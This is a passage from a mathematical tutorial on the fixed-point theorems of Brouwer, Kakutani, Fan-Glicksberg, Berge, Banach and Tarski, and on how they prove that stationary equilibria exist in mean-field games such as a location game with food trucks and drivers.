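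Such ties are common when agents choose among finitely many actions. Neumann (2019), in *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, proves for a class of such games that either two actions tie at some population distribution or the same action is optimal at every distribution. Existing models of corruption, botnet defence and workers choosing between two sectors all have ties. According to Neumann, the work on corruption and botnets considers only stationary equilibria in deterministic strategies. The game with F(2) = 0.72 has no equilibrium of that kind.

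Neumann allows randomisation to ensure that a stationary equilibrium exists. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) has a similar proposition for discrete-time games with finitely many states and actions, which may have no pure mean-field equilibrium but do have a mean-field equilibrium once agents can randomise.

In this example, we can prove that an equilibrium exists without a fixed-point theorem for correspondences. The difference V_st(2) − V_sw is continuous in q, positive at q = 0 and negative at q = 1, so it is zero somewhere in between. This argument works because only one probability is unknown. With two resource levels, agents may be indifferent in a busy location and in a quiet one at the same time. Two differences, each depending on both probabilities, must then be zero together, and a sign change in one of them does not prove that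 this happens.

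## The fixed-point theorems and what each hypothesis does

When several probabilities are unknown, existence proofs usually use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem or one of its extensions. Each theorem concerns a map that sends every point of a set K either to a point of K or to a subset of K.

### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer published the original theorem, for a solid ball, in *Über Abbildung von Mannigfaltigkeiten* (1911). Its usual form is that if K is a nonempty compact convex subset of m-dimensional space, then every continuous function f from K to itself has a point x with f(x) = x. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In finite dimensions, a set is *compact* if it is bounded and contains the limits of all its convergent sequences. A disc that includes its edge is both, but it stops being compact if the edge is removed and stops being convex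 if a hole is cut in the middle.

If K is the interval [0,1], the proof is the same sign-change argument as before. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it is zero somewhere. In higher dimensions, several differences must be zero at the same point. Border's *Fixed point theory* proves that they are, using Sperner's lemma, a result about numbered triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

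In a city with three neighbourhoods, the possible shares of drivers (x₁, x₂, x₃) form a triangle, because they are nonnegative and add up to 1. Let f be any continuous rule that turns today's shares into tomorrow's. We divide the triangle into small triangles and label each corner with the number (1, 2 or 3) of a neighbourhood that has some drivers today and no larger a share tomorrow. Such a neighbourhood always exists, because f cannot raise every positive share while the total stays at 1. By Sperner's lemma, at least one small triangle then has all three numbers at its corners.

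Repeating this with finer and finer subdivisions gives a sequence of fully numbered triangles, and by compactness some subsequence of them shrinks to a single point z. Since f is continuous, it raises none of the three shares at z. The shares still add up to 1, so f cannot lower any of them either, and f(z) = z.

### Kakutani's theorem

Best responses form a correspondence, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply to them directly. Kakutani extended the theorem to correspondences in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (1941). Let K again be a nonempty compact convex subset of m-dimensional space, and let Γ be a correspondence from K to K. If Γ has a closed graph and every Γ(x) is nonempty and convex, then x ∈ Γ(x) for some x in K.

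A correspondence Γ has a *closed graph* if limits of its input-output pairs are also input-output pairs. That is, if x_k → x, y_k → y and y_k ∈ Γ(x_k) for every k, then y ∈ Γ(x).

Many later statements of the theorem use *upper hemicontinuity* instead. This condition requires that every open set containing Γ(x) also contain Γ(x′) for all x′ close enough to x, so a small change in x cannot add points far from Γ(x). Cobzaş (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Locally Convex Spaces*, proves that a correspondence with closed values into a compact Hausdorff space has a closed graph exactly when it is upper hemicontinuous. The equivalence can fail without compactness. For example, the function equal to 1/x for x > 0 and to 0 at x = 0 has a closed graph, because 1/x grows without bound as x falls to 0 and the points (x, 1/x) therefore have no limit. But the function is not upper hemicontinuous at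 0.

The example of the ninety drivers shows how Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's. Their best response B is 1 when the share x of drivers in neighbourhood A is below ⅔, 0 when it is above ⅔, and the whole interval [0,1] at ⅔. Choosing one best response at each of the points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 and joining them with straight lines gives a continuous function that falls from 1 to 0 between x = 0.6 and x = 0.7. By Brouwer's theorem this function has a fixed point, which is 7/11, or about 0.636. With points a thousandth apart, the fixed point is about 0.6663.

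Each of these fixed points is a weighted average of the values 1 and 0, which are best responses at two neighbouring grid points. As the grid gets finer, both grid points approach ⅔. The closed graph ensures that 1 and 0 are both best responses at ⅔, and convexity ensures that their weighted averages are too. The proof in higher dimensions has the same steps. *The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem* (Delatte, 2022) follows the topologist Claude Berge's version of the proof, which differs little from Kakutani's.

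### Infinitely many dimensions

A strategy in the location game is an infinite list of probabilities, so K must lie in an infinite-dimensional space. In 1952, Fan (*Fixed-Point and Minimax Theorems in Locally Convex Topological Linear Spaces*) and Glicksberg (*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*) both extended Kakutani's theorem to such spaces. Their work completed a series of extensions, most of which Cobzaş recounts.

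| | Finite dimensions | Normed or Banach spaces | Locally convex spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Brouwer, 1911 | Schauder, 1930 | Tychonoff, 1935 |
| Correspondences | Kakutani, 1941 | Bohnenblust and Karlin, 1950 | Fan and Glicksberg, 1952 |

A *normed space* is a vector space in which every vector has a length, and a *Banach space* is a normed space in which every Cauchy sequence converges. Schauder proved in *Der Fixpunktsatz in Funktionalräumen* that a continuous function from a nonempty compact convex subset of a Banach space to itself has a fixed point. Tychonoff's theorem extends this to locally convex spaces, where a single length may not be enough to describe closeness.

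In their textbook *Infinite Dimensional Analysis*, Aliprantis and Border state the Fan-Glicksberg theorem as follows. Let K be a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space, and let Γ be a correspondence from K to K with closed graph and nonempty convex values. Then the set of fixed points of Γ is nonempty and compact.

Three of these terms depend on a *topology*, which specifies which sets are open and therefore which sequences converge.

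- A space is *Hausdorff* if any two different points lie in open sets that do not overlap. A sequence then has at most one limit.
- A vector space with a topology that makes addition and scaling continuous is *locally convex* if every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point.
- A set K is *compact* if, whenever a collection of open sets covers K, finitely many of them already cover it. In finite dimensions this agrees with the definition given earlier.

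Equivalently, K is compact if and only if every net in K has a subnet that converges to a point of K. This condition resembles the one used in the finite-dimensional argument. A *net* is like a sequence, but its index need not be a whole number. General topologies require nets because a limit point of a set may not be the limit of any sequence in the set. Sequences are enough for lists of probabilities indexed by (z,n) if convergence means that each entry converges.

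Glicksberg's proof uses a technique from Bohnenblust and Karlin to reduce the infinite-dimensional theorem to Kakutani's. Let U be a closed convex neighbourhood of zero that contains −u whenever it contains u, and call two points U-close if their difference lies in U.

1. Since K is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of K is U-close to at least one of them. Let S be the smallest convex set containing these points. It has finitely many dimensions and lies inside K.
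2. For each x in S, let Γ_U(x) be the set of points of S that are U-close to some point of Γ(x). This set is nonempty by the choice of S, and it is convex because both Γ(x) and U are. The new correspondence has a closed graph because Γ has one and K is compact.
3. By Kakutani's theorem, S contains a point x_U that belongs to Γ_U(x_U). So there is a point y_U in Γ(x_U) that is U-close to x_U, and x_U is an approximate fixed point of Γ.
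4. Now shrink U. The points x_U form a net, and by compactness a subnet converges to some x in K. The corresponding y_U converge to the same x, because the differences shrink to zero. Since y_U ∈ Γ(x_U) and the graph is closed, x ∈ Γ(x).

Local convexity enters in the second step, where a neighbourhood U that was not convex could make Γ_U(x) fail to be convex.

For example, let K be the set of all infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The distance between two lists is half the difference between their first entries, plus a quarter of the difference between their second entries, and so on. Replacing every entry after the tenth with zero moves a list by at most 1/1024, so every point of K is within 1/1024 of the ten-dimensional set of lists that are zero after the tenth entry. Kakutani's theorem gives an approximate fixed point in the corresponding set for each cutoff, and as the cutoff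 grows, a subsequence of these points converges to an exact fixed point.

The set of fixed points is compact because a limit of fixed points is also a fixed point, again by the closed graph.

### Removing one hypothesis at a time

A fixed point may not exist if the graph is not closed. Let f(x) = 1 for x ≤ ½ and f(x) = 0 for x > ½. This function maps [0,1] to itself. Its only values are 0 and 1, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so it has no fixed point. The interval is compact and convex, and each value is a single point, which is a nonempty convex set. The only hypothesis that fails is the closed graph, since the graph contains the points (½ + 1/k, 0) but not their limit (½, 0).

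Adding the missing point gives a correspondence with the value {0,1} at ½. Its graph is closed, but it still has no fixed point because ½ does not belong to {0,1}. This value is not convex, since it contains nothing between 0 and 1. If we replace it with the whole interval [0,1], all the hypotheses hold and ½ is a fixed point. The mixed equilibrium of the small game in the previous section is a fixed point of this kind.

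To see why the values must be nonempty, let Γ(x) = {1} for x ≤ ⅓, Γ(x) = {0} for x ≥ ⅔, and Γ(x) = ∅ in between. The graph is closed and every value is convex, including the empty set, but Γ has no fixed point. Empty values arise in games where some player has no best response, for example when a player can choose any number below 1 and a larger number always gives a higher payoff.

The set K must also be convex. If K contains only the points 0 and 1, the function that swaps them is continuous and has no fixed point. The small game has the same problem when agents cannot randomise, because each of its two pure rules is the best response to the other. If agents can randomise, the set of rules becomes the whole interval between these two, which is convex.

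In finite dimensions, K can fail to be compact because it is unbounded or because it is missing one of its limit points. The function x → x + 1 maps the unbounded half-line [0,∞) to itself and has no fixed point. The function x → x/2 maps (0,1] to itself, but its only possible fixed point is 0, which is not in the set.

In infinite dimensions, a set can fail to be compact even though it is bounded and contains all its limits. Let ℓ² be the space of infinite lists x = (x₁, x₂, …) whose squares have a finite sum, with length

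‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …).

Its unit ball contains all lists of length at most 1 and is convex. Consider the function

f(x) = (√(1 − ‖x‖²), x₁, x₂, …),

which moves every entry one place to the right and inserts a new first entry. The square of the new length is (1 − ‖x‖²) + ‖x‖² = 1, so f maps the ball to itself. It is also continuous. But suppose f(x) = x. Then x has length 1, so the inserted entry is 0 and x₁ = 0. Comparing the other entries gives x₂ = x₁ = 0, x₃ = x₂ = 0 and so on, which means that x has length 0, a contradiction.

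The map f has approximate fixed points, so Glicksberg's argument fails at the step that uses compactness to find a limit. Let x have n entries equal to 1/√n followed by zeros. Its length is 1, and f(x) is the same block moved one place to the right. The two lists differ only at the two ends of the block, so their distance is √(2/n), which is 0.1 when n = 200. The distance tends to zero as n grows, but the lists x do not converge to any point of the ball, because their entries all shrink to zero while their length stays at 1.

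### The choice of topology

We can make the unit ball of ℓ² compact by changing what convergence means. Suppose a sequence of lists counts as convergent whenever each entry converges, even if the distance to the limit does not shrink to zero. Let e_k be the list with 1 in the k-th place and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these lists are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges in distance. But the sequence converges entry by entry to the zero list, because each entry is 0 once k has passed it. With this topology, every sequence in the ball has a subsequence that converges to a point of the ball, and the ball is compact.

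But f is no longer continuous. It sends e_k to e_(k+1), so f(e_k) also converges to the zero list, yet f sends the zero list itself to e₁, because that list has length 0 and the inserted entry is 1. Continuity is therefore the only hypothesis of Tychonoff's theorem that fails here, whereas only compactness fails with the distance topology.

The entry-by-entry topology has fewer open sets than the distance topology, so there are fewer open covers to check and compactness is easier to satisfy. More sequences also converge. This makes continuity harder to satisfy for a payoff, which must converge along every convergent sequence of strategies. For a map from K to itself, the effect can go either way, because the outputs also converge more easily. In this example, continuity fails because of the additional convergent input sequences.

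An existence proof therefore needs a topology with few enough open sets to make K compact, but enough to keep the correspondence's graph closed. Glicksberg had to choose such a topology when applying the theorem to games in which players choose from a compact set such as [0,1]. A mixed strategy in such a game is a probability distribution over that set. If the distance between two distributions on [0,1] is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of choices, then choosing 1/k for certain stays as far as possible from choosing 0 for certain, however large k is, and the set of mixed strategies is not compact.

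Glicksberg instead used the *weak\* topology*, in which distributions converge if the average of every continuous function converges. Choosing 1/k for certain now converges to choosing 0 for certain, and the set of mixed strategies is compact. Expected payoffs remain continuous because Glicksberg assumed that payoffs are continuous in the players' choices. If the payoff jumped at 0, the expected payoff from choosing 1/k could fail to converge to the expected payoff from choosing 0.

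### Berge's maximum theorem

Existence proofs for games need to show that best responses have a closed graph. Berge's maximum theorem, from 1959, gives conditions for this. Let θ stand for everything a player takes as given, let C(θ) be the set of choices available to the player, and let g(θ,y) be the payoff from choosing y. Suppose that g is continuous in θ and y together, and that C is a continuous correspondence with nonempty compact values. Then the largest attainable payoff is a continuous function of θ, and the set of best choices

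M(θ) = { y ∈ C(θ) : g(θ,y) ≥ g(θ,y′) for every y′ ∈ C(θ) }

is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous in θ. When the choices lie in a Hausdorff space, M therefore has a closed graph.

A correspondence is continuous if it is both upper and lower hemicontinuous. *Lower hemicontinuity* means that choices cannot appear only in the limit. If θ_k → θ and y′ is available at θ, then there are choices y_k, with y_k available at θ_k, that converge to y′.

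The closed graph takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that θ_k → θ, that y_k is a best choice at θ_k, and that y_k → y. By upper hemicontinuity, y is available at θ. Let y′ be any other choice available at θ, and let y′_k be choices available at θ_k that converge to y′. Since y_k is a best choice,

g(θ_k, y_k) ≥ g(θ_k, y′_k)

for every k. Both sides converge because g is continuous, and the inequality survives in the limit, so g(θ,y) ≥ g(θ,y′). Hence y is a best choice at θ.

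A strict advantage can shrink to a tie in the limit, but it cannot become a disadvantage. For the ninety drivers, A's advantage disappears as x rises to ⅔, but A is still a best response there. New best responses may also appear at the limit. At x = ⅔, choosing A with probability ½ is optimal, although it is not optimal at any nearby x. So M need not be lower hemicontinuous, even when C is.

The conclusion can fail if the available choices change abruptly. Suppose a player wants the largest possible y and can choose from [0,1] when θ = 0 but can only choose 0 when θ > 0. The best choice is 0 for every positive θ and 1 at θ = 0, so the graph of best choices does not contain the limit (0,0). Here C is upper but not lower hemicontinuous. This difficulty does not arise in the location game because an agent can choose any probability of staying from 0 to 1, whatever the others do.

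In that game, a best response at the state (z,n) is a probability y that maximises

yV_st(z,n) + (1 − y)V_sw.

If the continuation payoff V_st(z,n) and the switching payoff V_sw depend continuously on what the agent takes as given, Berge's theorem shows that the best responses at each state have a closed graph. The hard part is proving this continuity.

Berge's theorem does not ensure that the set of best choices is convex. If the payoff from y in [0,1] is (y − ½)², the only best choices are 0 and 1. In the location game the objective is linear in y, so its maximisers are 0 alone, 1 alone or the whole interval.

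*Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem* (2018) describes how Berge proved the theorem from separate results. The set M(θ) is the intersection of the available choices with the choices that attain the maximum. Berge had already shown that if one correspondence is compact-valued and upper hemicontinuous and another has a closed graph, their intersection is also compact-valued and upper hemicontinuous. Seven years before Berge's proof, Glicksberg had inferred a closed graph from continuous payoffs for games with fixed strategy sets.

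### Banach's contraction theorem

None of the theorems so far provides a practical way to find a fixed point or shows that there is only one. Banach's contraction theorem, from 1922, does both under stronger assumptions. Let K be a nonempty *complete* metric space, meaning that sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another have limits in K. Suppose that there is a number c < 1 such that

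distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c × distance(x, y)

for all x and y in K. Then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying f from any starting point converges to it. K does not have to be compact or convex.

f cannot have two fixed points, because it would leave the distance between them unchanged, while the inequality requires that distance to shrink. The inequality also implies that each application of f multiplies a point's distance to the fixed point by at most c. For example, f(x) = 1 − x/2 on [0,1] has c = ½. Starting at 0, it gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and the distance to the fixed point ⅔ halves at every step. Brouwer's theorem also covers f(x) = 1 − x, whose fixed point is ½, but applying this function repeatedly from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

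In the location game, Banach's theorem shows that a single agent's value function exists and is unique when the other agents' strategy, the arrival rate κ and the switching payoff V_sw are fixed. Substituting any bounded guess for the value V(z,n) in every state into the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations gives a new V. If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, the new values differ by at most γD, because averaging and taking a maximum do not enlarge the difference. With γ = 0.95, repeating this substitution 100 times reduces the error to at most 0.6 per cent of its initial size.

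A contraction argument is harder to apply to the circular dependence between strategies and aggregates, because a contraction is continuous, while a best response can jump from 0 to 1 after an arbitrarily small change in the aggregates. The argument would also prove uniqueness, so it cannot work for a game with several equilibria.

### Tarski's theorem and games with complementarities

Tarski's theorem requires the function to be increasing rather than continuous. Its domain must be a *complete lattice*, a partially ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Examples are the interval [0,1] and the set of all strategies, ordered so that ξ ≥ ξ′ when, in every state, ξ gives at least as large a probability of staying as ξ′ does. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proves that if K is a complete lattice and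 f is an increasing function from K to K, meaning that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then the fixed points of f form a nonempty complete lattice. In particular, f has a largest and a smallest fixed point.

To find the largest fixed point, let u be the least upper bound of all points x with x ≤ f(x). Any such x satisfies x ≤ u, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). So f(u) is an upper bound of these points, and u ≤ f(u) because u is the least one. Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is also one of these points and f(u) ≤ u. Therefore f(u) = u.

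This argument uses neither continuity nor convexity. The function equal to ¼ up to ½ and to ¾ afterwards is discontinuous, but it is increasing and has the fixed points ¼ and ¾. An increasing function on the interval can only jump upwards, and an upward jump cannot carry its graph from above the diagonal to below it. The function that drops from 1 to 0 at ½ has no fixed point because it jumps down across the diagonal. The lattice does have to be complete. Tarski cites a result by Anne Davis that every incomplete lattice has an increasing function with no fixed point.

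Repeatedly applying an increasing function, starting from the lowest point, may give a sequence whose limit is not a fixed point. Suppose that f moves every x below ½ halfway towards ½, and every x from ½ upwards halfway towards 1. Starting at 0, the sequence is 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, with limit ½. But f(½) = ¾, so ½ is not a fixed point. If we restart from ½, the sequence converges to 1, which is the only fixed point. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) proves Tarski's theorem by restarting from each limit in this way, possibly infinitely many times.

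Tarski's theorem suits games in which high actions by others make a player's own high actions more worthwhile. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (Adlakha and Johari, 2010) uses it to prove that such games have mean-field equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, computer users invest in protecting their own machines, but a machine remains at risk if others on the network are insecure. Other examples include recommendation systems that work better when more people maintain their profiles, and traders who search for partners.

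Adlakha and Johari rank population distributions by *first-order stochastic dominance*, in which one distribution is higher than another if every increasing function has at least as large an average under it. They assume that a higher population raises the return to a higher state and action, and that high states and actions make high states more likely later. They show that a higher population leads agents to choose higher strategies, and that higher strategies produce a higher long-run population. Optimal strategies and invariant distributions need not be unique, so Adlakha and Johari take the largest of each. This gives an increasing function from population distributions to population distributions, which has a fixed point by Tarski's theorem. The same is true if they take the smallest of each.

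The order structure also implies that, among the equilibria whose strategies increase with an agent's state, one has the highest population distribution and one has the lowest. A simple learning process leads to both. In each period, agents observe the current distribution, assume that it will last forever and act optimally on that assumption. The process converges to the lowest of these equilibria if all agents start in the lowest possible state, and to the highest if they all start in the highest state.

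The location game generally lacks this structure because crowding makes a location less attractive. In the small game, for instance, an agent's best response falls as q rises.

Applying a decreasing best response twice gives an increasing map, but its fixed points need not be equilibria. If all ninety drivers start in A and repeatedly follow their best response, they all move to B and then back to A. Everyone being in A is therefore a fixed point of the double map, but it is not an equilibrium because every driver there would rather be in B.

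## Writing the conditions as a correspondence with convex values

The Fan-Glicksberg theorem applies to a single correspondence from a set to itself. The location game has three equilibrium conditions and five unknowns: the strategy ξ, the arrival rate κ, the switching payoff V_sw, the invariant distribution π and the continuation payoffs V_st. Before applying the theorem, we must choose which unknowns to use as coordinates, solve for the others in terms of these, and decide what the correspondence returns. The correspondence must have convex values, and its fixed points must be equilibria. Depending on these choices, convexity can fail even when agents can randomise.

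### The map R

Yang and colleagues use two coordinates, ξ and V_sw, and obtain everything else from them in order:

1. The strategy ξ determines κ(ξ), the only arrival rate that gives an average of β agents per location.
2. Together, ξ and κ(ξ) determine the invariant distribution π.
3. The Bellman equations, with rivals who use ξ and arrive at rate κ(ξ), determine V_st.
4. Comparing V_st with V_sw in every state gives the set of optimal strategies, X(ξ,V_sw) = OPT(ξ, κ(ξ), V_sw).
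5. Averaging V_st(z,n+1) over π gives the expected payoff on arrival, V_arr(ξ,V_sw).

The correspondence is then

R(ξ,V_sw) = X(ξ,V_sw) × {V_arr(ξ,V_sw)}.

Its value is the set of all pairs that combine an optimal strategy with the payoff on arrival.

In the food-truck game with F(2) = 0.72, suppose that agents leave whenever they have company (q = 0) and that V_sw is 2. A lone agent expects only 1.866 from staying, and others expect less, so the only optimal strategy is to leave everywhere. A new arrival then expects 0.676 at its first decision and, if it survives, 2 afterwards, for a total of 0.676 + ½ × 2 = 1.676. R therefore returns the pair (always leave, 1.676). This differs from the input in both coordinates, so the input is not an equilibrium. At the equilibrium values q = 0.449 and V_sw = 1.435, R returns the segment of all pairs with q from 0 to 1 and a payoff of 1.435, which includes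 the input.

The fixed points of R are exactly the mean-field equilibria. Suppose first that (ξ,V_sw) belongs to R(ξ,V_sw), and set κ = κ(ξ). Then

- ξ ∈ OPT(ξ, κ, V_sw), which is the optimality condition;
- V_sw = V_arr(ξ,V_sw), which is the condition on the switching payoff;
- the average number of agents per location is β, by the definition of κ(ξ).

Conversely, let (ξ, κ, V_sw) be an equilibrium. The density condition holds for only one arrival rate, so κ equals κ(ξ). The other two conditions then mean that (ξ,V_sw) belongs to R(ξ,V_sw). Yang and colleagues later apply the theorem on a smaller set of strategies and payoffs, but a fixed point there is still a fixed point of R.

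The values of R are also nonempty and convex. Each state has either a single optimal probability of staying or, at a tie, the whole interval from 0 to 1, so X(ξ,V_sw) is a product of points and intervals. For example, it is a square when two states have ties. Multiplying it by the single number V_arr keeps it convex.

One could also remove V_sw from the coordinates. With ξ fixed, changing V_sw by D changes V_arr by at most γD, because an agent collects V_sw only after surviving at least one decision. By Banach's theorem, exactly one switching payoff then satisfies V_sw = V_arr(ξ,V_sw). In the food-truck game with q = 0, this payoff is 1.443, and repeated substitution starting from 2 passes through 1.676 and converges to it. A map with ξ as its only coordinate would have the same equilibria, but the proof would need to show that this payoff varies continuously with ξ. Yang and colleagues keep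 V_sw as a coordinate and use the fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable values of ξ and V_sw exist together.

### Computing aggregates from the input

R computes κ from the input ξ, the strategy that the population already uses, rather than from each optimal strategy ζ that it returns. This choice makes no difference at a fixed point, where ζ = ξ, but it is essential for convexity.

To see why, suppose we made κ a third coordinate and returned each optimal strategy with its own arrival rate κ(ζ). In the food-truck game at the tie, every q from 0 to 1 is optimal, so the value would contain all the pairs (q, κ(q)). The midpoint of (0, 0.768) and (1, 0.580) is (½, 0.674), but κ(½) is about 0.685, so the value would contain both endpoints but not their midpoint. The pairs form a curve that is not convex, so neither Kakutani's theorem nor its extension applies. If we instead returned the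 input's arrival rate, 0.694, with every q, the pairs would form a straight segment, which is convex.

In economic terms, a single agent who switches from one optimal strategy to another does not affect how often agents arrive at a location. κ would change only if the whole population switched, and a best response describes one agent's choice.

Whether a set of strategies is convex also depends on the coordinates used to represent them. When payoffs never rise with crowding, Yang and colleagues look for an equilibrium in threshold strategies. Suppose a location has one resource level, and staying is strictly better than leaving with one or two agents present, equally good with three or four, and strictly worse with more. The thresholds x = 3 and x = 5 are both optimal. Averaging the two strategies state by state gives a probability of ½ of staying with three agents and also with four, which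 is not a threshold strategy. Averaging the thresholds gives x = 4, which is also optimal, as is every other number from 3 to 5. The set of threshold strategies is therefore not convex when each strategy is represented as a list of probabilities, but it is convex when each is represented by its thresholds. Yang and colleagues write R in terms of thresholds in their numerical work.

### Updating the distribution by one step

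R requires the long-run distribution for every strategy, which Elokda and colleagues avoid computing. In their games, states describe agents rather than locations. For instance, a state could record whether a driver is late for work and therefore more sensitive to delays. There are finitely many states and actions. Let f be the population distribution, which gives the share of agents in each state, and let ξ(a|x) be the probability that an agent in state x chooses action a. Elokda and colleagues also allow several types of agents with different discount factors, but one type with discount factor α is enough to explain the construction.

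Their coordinates are ξ and f. Both the reward r(x,a) and the probability p(x′|x,a) of moving from x to x′ may depend on them. Let V(x) be the discounted payoff of an agent who starts in x and follows ξ forever while ξ and f stay as they are, and let

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + α Σ p(x′|x,a) V(x′)

be the payoff from choosing a now and following ξ from the next period on. A one-step best response in state x is any probability distribution over the actions that maximise Q(x,a). The correspondence, which Elokda and colleagues call SE for stationary equilibrium, returns

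{one-step best responses in every state} × {fP},

where P is the transition matrix when everyone uses ξ, and fP is the population distribution one period later.

One-step best responses can be poor plans. Suppose a driver can pay 1 to have a broken van running the next day, and can earn 10 with a running van, which then breaks down again. Let ξ be the strategy of never repairing the van and never working, and let α be 0.9. A driver who expects to follow ξ from tomorrow on should work today if the van is running, but should not repair a broken van, because under ξ it would stand idle once repaired. A driver who could revise the whole plan would repair the broken van and gain at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

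But this ξ is not a fixed point, since working is better than idling when the van runs. At a fixed point, one-step optimality is enough. There, ξ chooses only actions that maximise Q, so in every state

V(x) = Σ ξ(a|x) Q(x,a) = max over a of Q(x,a).

This is the Bellman equation of the agent's full decision problem. By Banach's theorem, its only solution is the optimal value, so V is the optimal value and ξ, which attains it, is optimal among all plans. Elokda and colleagues give the same argument in terms of policy iteration, an algorithm that improves a strategy one step at a time and stops only at an optimal one. If it starts at ξ, it stops immediately. Conversely, a strategy that a single deviation could improve is not optimal.

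With one-step responses, continuity is easy to prove. V solves a linear system, so V = (I − αP)⁻¹r̄, where I is the identity matrix and r̄ lists the expected reward in each state under ξ. V varies continuously with ξ and f whenever r and p do. The best responses then have a closed graph by Berge's theorem, and a fixed point exists by Kakutani's theorem.

The second factor contains only the distribution fP, so it is convex. A fixed point requires f = fP, so f must be invariant. The invariant distribution need not be unique. If agents never changed state, every distribution would be invariant, and SE would return f unchanged. The chain also need not converge. If all agents switched between two states every period, the equal split would still be a fixed point, although no other starting distribution would lead to it.

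Stationarity can even be expressed as a best response. In the static game that Elokda and colleagues construct, there is one population for each state, with payoffs Q, and an additional population whose "actions" are the states and whose payoffs are the entries of fP − f. In a Nash equilibrium, this additional population cannot do better with any other distribution σ, so

(fP − f) · (f − σ) ≥ 0

for every σ. Setting σ = fP makes the left-hand side minus the squared length of fP − f. That can be nonnegative only if fP = f.

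The one-step update does not carry over directly to the location game, where time is continuous and n has no upper limit. To update π over a short time h, we would add h times the net flow into each state. Probability leaves a state with n agents at a rate of at least λn(1 − γ), so for any fixed h, the outflow from a sufficiently crowded state exceeds the probability it holds, and its updated probability could be negative. Solving for the invariant distribution avoids this problem, but we then have to prove that the distribution exists and is unique.

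### Maps on distributions alone

The strategy can also be left out of the coordinates. Adlakha and colleagues take a population distribution f as the only unknown and define

Φ(f) = the set of invariant distributions that result when agents use a strategy that is optimal against f.

The set Φ(f) contains every invariant distribution of a single agent's state under a strategy that is optimal for that agent when the population is held fixed at f. If f is a fixed point of Φ, meaning that f belongs to Φ(f), some strategy that is optimal against f has f as an invariant distribution, and this strategy and f form an equilibrium. Conversely, the population distribution in any equilibrium is a fixed point of Φ.

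This leaves fewer unknowns. Neumann discusses a model of botnet defence with four states and two actions, defending one's computer or leaving it unprotected. The distribution over states has three free numbers, and a strategy would add four more. Neumann studies such games in continuous time, with finitely many states and actions. She proves that a stationary equilibrium exists if rewards depend continuously on the distribution and transition rates are Lipschitz-continuous in it, meaning that the rates change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution. The same conditions guarantee equilibria in which the distribution changes over time. For an earlier model, Gomes and colleagues needed additional assumptions in the stationary case.

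A fixed point of Φ does not always determine the strategy, because several actions may be optimal against the same distribution. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2020) therefore defines an equilibrium as a distribution paired with a strategy, although the existence problem can be stated for the distribution alone.

The population distribution must also contain everything an agent needs to know about the others, and in the location game it does not. Suppose there is one resource level, with λ = 1 and γ = ½. If all agents leave at every decision and κ is 1, the number of agents at a location has a Poisson distribution with mean 1. If all agents choose to stay and κ is ½, agents depart half as often and the distribution is the same. But for an agent with one companion, the companion departs at rate 1 in the first case and ½ in the second,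 so the value of staying may differ. An agent in this game therefore needs to know what its rivals do, which is why R includes ξ among its coordinates.

### State-action frequencies

It is not obvious that Φ has convex values. Different optimal strategies lead to different invariant distributions, and the relationship between them is usually curved. Consider drivers who are either resting or working. A resting driver starts work the next day with probability p, which the driver chooses, and a working driver goes back to resting with probability ½. In the long run, as many drivers start work as stop, so

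p × (share resting) = ½ × (share working),

and the share resting is 1/(1 + 2p).

Suppose that, against some population f, starting work and continuing to rest are worth the same, so that every p is optimal. With p = 0 everyone ends up resting, and with p = 1 a third do. The midpoint of these two pairs is p = ½ with a share of ⅔ resting, but p = ½ leads to a share of ½. The pairs of strategies and invariant distributions therefore form a curve, like the pairs (q, κ(q)) in the food-truck game.

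The curve becomes straight if we record how often each combination of state and action occurs:

| p | Resting, continues to rest | Resting, starts work | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The row for p = ¼ is halfway between the other two. Let y be the share of all drivers who are resting and start work. The balance equation is then y = ½ × (share working), which is linear, whereas the original equation multiplies two unknowns, p and the share resting. The halfway point has p = ¼ instead of ½ because, in an equal mixture of the two populations, three times as many resting drivers come from the population that never works as from the one that always starts work.

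Adlakha and colleagues use this weighting to prove that Φ(f) is convex when agents can randomise over finitely many actions. Let g₁ and g₂ be invariant distributions under strategies ξ₁ and ξ₂ that are both optimal against f, and let g = δg₁ + (1 − δ)g₂ for some δ between 0 and 1. In every state x with g(x) > 0, define

ξ(a|x) = [δg₁(x)ξ₁(a|x) + (1 − δ)g₂(x)ξ₂(a|x)] / g(x),

and in the remaining states let ξ equal ξ₁. Multiplying by g(x) shows that the frequency of each state-action combination under g and ξ is the weighted average of its frequencies under the two original pairs. Both sets of frequencies satisfy the linear balance equations, so their average does too, and g is invariant under ξ. In every state, ξ randomises only among actions that ξ₁ or ξ₂ might choose there. All of these are optimal against f, so ξ is optimal as well. Hence g belongs to Φ(f). For the drivers, δ = ½ gives

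(½ × 1 × 0 + ½ × ⅓ × 1) / (⅔) = ¼

as the probability that a resting driver starts work.

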